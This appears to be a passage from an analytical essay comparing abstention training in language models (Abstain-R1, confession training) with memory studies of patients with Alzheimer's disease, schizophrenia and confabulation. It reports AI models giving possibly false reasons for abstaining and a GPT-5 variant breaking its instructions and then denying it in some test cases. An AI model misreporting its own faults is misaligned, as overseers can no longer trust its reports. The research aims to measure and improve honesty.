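Reinforced Hesitation assumes that every question has an answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to recognise questions that don't, such as a request for the value of *x*² + *y* when nothing in the problem defines *y*. They started with Qwen2.5-3B and fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward was:

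- on an answerable question, 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know";
- on an unanswerable question, 0 for any answer, 0.3 for "I don't know" and 1 for "I don't know" with a correct explanation of what is missing.

This reward discourages a model from admitting its own ignorance. When a question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer, a guess earns at least 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. Suppose the model would have a 50% chance of being right if the question were sound. It should then abstain only if it is more than 60% sure that the question is faulty, or more than 83% sure if it can't correctly explain the fault. Abstain-R1 therefore learns to say "I don't know" to questions that nobody could answer, rather than to admit gaps in its own knowledge.

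Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions. In the table, d′ and c measure how well "I don't know" distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

| Version | Right, answerable | Wrong, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Original with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 1.0 | +0.2 |
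| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Full training (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Full training, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.9 | +2.1 |

The full training improved discrimination. Wrong answers to answerable questions fell by 10 percentage points while right answers rose by 8, and a shift in bias alone could not have caused both changes. But five examples in the prompt, without any training, raised d′ from −0.4 to 1.0. The original model may already have had much of the ability but needed to be shown when or how to abstain.

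Removing the penalty for needless abstention changed almost nothing but the model's bias toward abstaining. Abstention rose on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and d′ stayed at 1.3. Someone who saw only the results for unanswerable questions would have preferred this version, because it abstained on 82% of them.

The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. On Abstain-QA, which Liang and colleagues did not use in training, the model's abstention rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable questions and from 15.3% to 16.8% on answerable ones. This raised d′ from 0.5 to 0.7, a much smaller gain than on the main test. On SelfAware, also not used in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 82% to 91%. Liang and colleagues report no figure for answerable questions on that test, so the increase could reflect better discrimination, a greater tendency to abstain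 on all questions, or both.

Abstain-R1 abstained on more of the main test's unanswerable questions than any larger model in the comparison, including Qwen2.5-32B. But Qwen2.5-32B abstained on fewer answerable questions, and its d′ was about 1.4, so it distinguished the two kinds about as well as Abstain-R1 did. This is still a good result for Abstain-R1, which is about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-32B.

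### Training that removes abstention

Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found that after reasoning training, models abstained less on questions they should not answer. The last row of the previous table covers both these questions and ones a model should answer. The model in that row was trained without unanswerable questions and stopped abstaining almost entirely.

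This version did better on answerable questions. Compared with the original model, right answers rose by 19 points, to 10 points above Abstain-R1, and wrong answers stayed at 32%. However, it also answered 96% of the unanswerable questions. A developer who tested only for accuracy on answerable questions would choose this version over Abstain-R1 without seeing that it rarely abstains when it should.

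The c of +2.1 indicates an extreme reluctance to abstain. Its d′ is less certain because so few abstentions remained.

### Reasons given for abstaining

A trained model may be right to say "I don't know" and still give a false reason for it. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on the knights-and-knaves puzzles. The model cited time or effort in 59% of them, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". It said the puzzle was too hard in 23%, described a contradiction in the reasoning in 14%, and mentioned the number of cases to check in 5%.

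The reasons involving time may be true, because the prompt told the model to abstain if it could not find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. A researcher could check how many tokens the model had used when it gave up, or raise the limit and see whether it then solved the puzzle. In one case, the copy with a penalty of 10 followed the same reasoning as the unpenalised copy but stopped one step short of the solution, citing time and complexity.

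The reasons also didn't show which abstentions were necessary. They were similar whether abstaining avoided an error or the puzzle was one that copies with lower penalties often solved.

Abstain-R1's explanations are easier to grade because each unanswerable question came with a reference explanation of what was missing. When the model abstained on these questions, another model judged its explanation correct 81% of the time. In the other 19%, the model was right to abstain, but its explanation did not match the reference.

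### Confessing faults

OpenAI has trained a model to report its own faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), a version of GPT-5 answers a prompt, then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this "confession" depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

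In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. To find how often a fault leads to a false denial, a researcher has to divide the number of unconfessed faults by the total number of faults. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its faults, and if it had broken them in half of cases, 9%.

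A model that confessed every time would have no false denials, so the check also has to measure the rate of false confessions. The paper reports that the model often confessed honestly and that training improved this only modestly. Much of the honesty therefore seems to predate the training, and asking for a separate account may have brought it out.

### Changing the bias in patients

People with Alzheimer's disease who say "yes" too readily in recognition tests can become more cautious when told to. In *Response Bias and Response Monitoring*, Deason, Tat and colleagues (2017) tested whether patients with mild Alzheimer's disease would also adjust without instructions. Words studied earlier made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the test, and both the patients and healthy older people changed their answers to suit the proportion.

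The patients were more likely to estimate that they had seen more old words than new ones, while the healthy people tended to estimate the reverse. Deason and colleagues conclude that the patients say "yes" so often because they believe more of the words are old. They also conclude that the patients can still monitor their own answers. If so, the patients' bias comes partly from a mistaken starting estimate, which a doctor might correct by telling them the true proportion of old words.

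More caution doesn't always help. Malone and Turk (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Item-Specific Encoding and Conservative Responding to Reduce False Memories*, studied people with mild Alzheimer's disease, people with milder memory problems and healthy older people. Conservative responding on its own tended to worsen performance in the healthy group and the group with milder memory problems.

Betting can make people less confident in their errors without changing the errors. In *Monetary Incentives Increase Metacognitive Confidence in Source Memory Performance*, Szczepanowski, Cichoń and colleagues (2020) had 39 patients with schizophrenia and 50 healthy people perform simple actions and imagine others. The participants later labeled each action on a longer list as performed, imagined or new. Half of them rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and the other half bet one of six amounts of imaginary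 money on each answer.

Participants gave about as many right answers and made about as many source errors with bets as with ratings. But when they wrongly called an old action "new", which is a false denial, their confidence averaged 4.2 with bets and 4.8 with ratings, on the same six-step scale. Both patients and healthy people were also less confident in their other errors with bets.

Szczepanowski and colleagues interpret this as better judgement of one's own memory. Average confidence in right answers was also slightly lower with bets (5.0 against 5.3), though not significantly so in statistical terms, so some of the effect may be a general reluctance to risk money, even imaginary money. The gap between right and wrong answers was wider with bets, which supports their interpretation, but a step on the money scale may not be equivalent to a step on the confidence scale.

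### Feedback for confabulating patients

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in Granada that did more than shift patients towards saying "I don't know". Patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks. In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories and personal photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The patient also had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and who had presented it or who it was about.

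The therapist then went through every answer and showed the original items again, so the patient could see which answers were wrong. The instructions included the advice "If you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing."

Ten patients received the treatment and ten waited for three weeks. The table gives the average number of each kind of answer in three test sessions without feedback.

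| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The treated patients confabulated far less and gave nearly twice as many correct answers without leaving more questions unanswered, so extra caution can't explain the change. Their errors about the source of a memory also fell by about half, from 25.1 to 12.2. Because the therapist also told patients to pay more attention to the items, they may have learned the material better as well as become better at judging their memories.

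Fifteen treated patients, including five who had first been in the waiting group, took the same standard word-recognition test before and after treatment. After treatment they recognised slightly more of the 16 old words (13.2 against 12.6) and wrongly accepted fewer new ones (7.4 against 12.5). If the test had 28 new words, as the reported scores imply, d′ rose from 0.9 to 1.6 and c moved from −0.3 to −0.15. The patients became better at telling old words from new and less biased towards "yes". But no untreated patients repeated the test, so practice may explain part of the gain.

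The trial had other design weaknesses. The researchers assigned patients to the groups in turn, not at random. Some patients in the waiting group then left hospital before treatment, so the researchers began assigning people from the city of Granada to that group and people from elsewhere to immediate treatment. Five of the ten waiting patients never received the treatment. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the researchers registered the trial only after seeing the results. The waiting patients also had no other sessions, so regular attention from a therapist could have contributed to the benefit.

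Even so, the difference between the groups was very large, and the five waiting patients who later had the treatment improved too, averaging 11 confabulations afterwards. Relatives reported fewer arguments at home. It is uncertain how long the benefit lasts, because the researchers followed up only five patients. The trial also excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so it doesn't show whether the treatment would help a patient like C.

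Patients in the treatment saw the original item after each mistake, whereas Reinforced Hesitation gave the model only a score. To match the treatment more closely, researchers could show a model the relevant part of the transcript each time it falsely denied having said something, then test it on new conversations. In the reality monitoring study, feedback shifted the models' average bias but did not raise their average d′.
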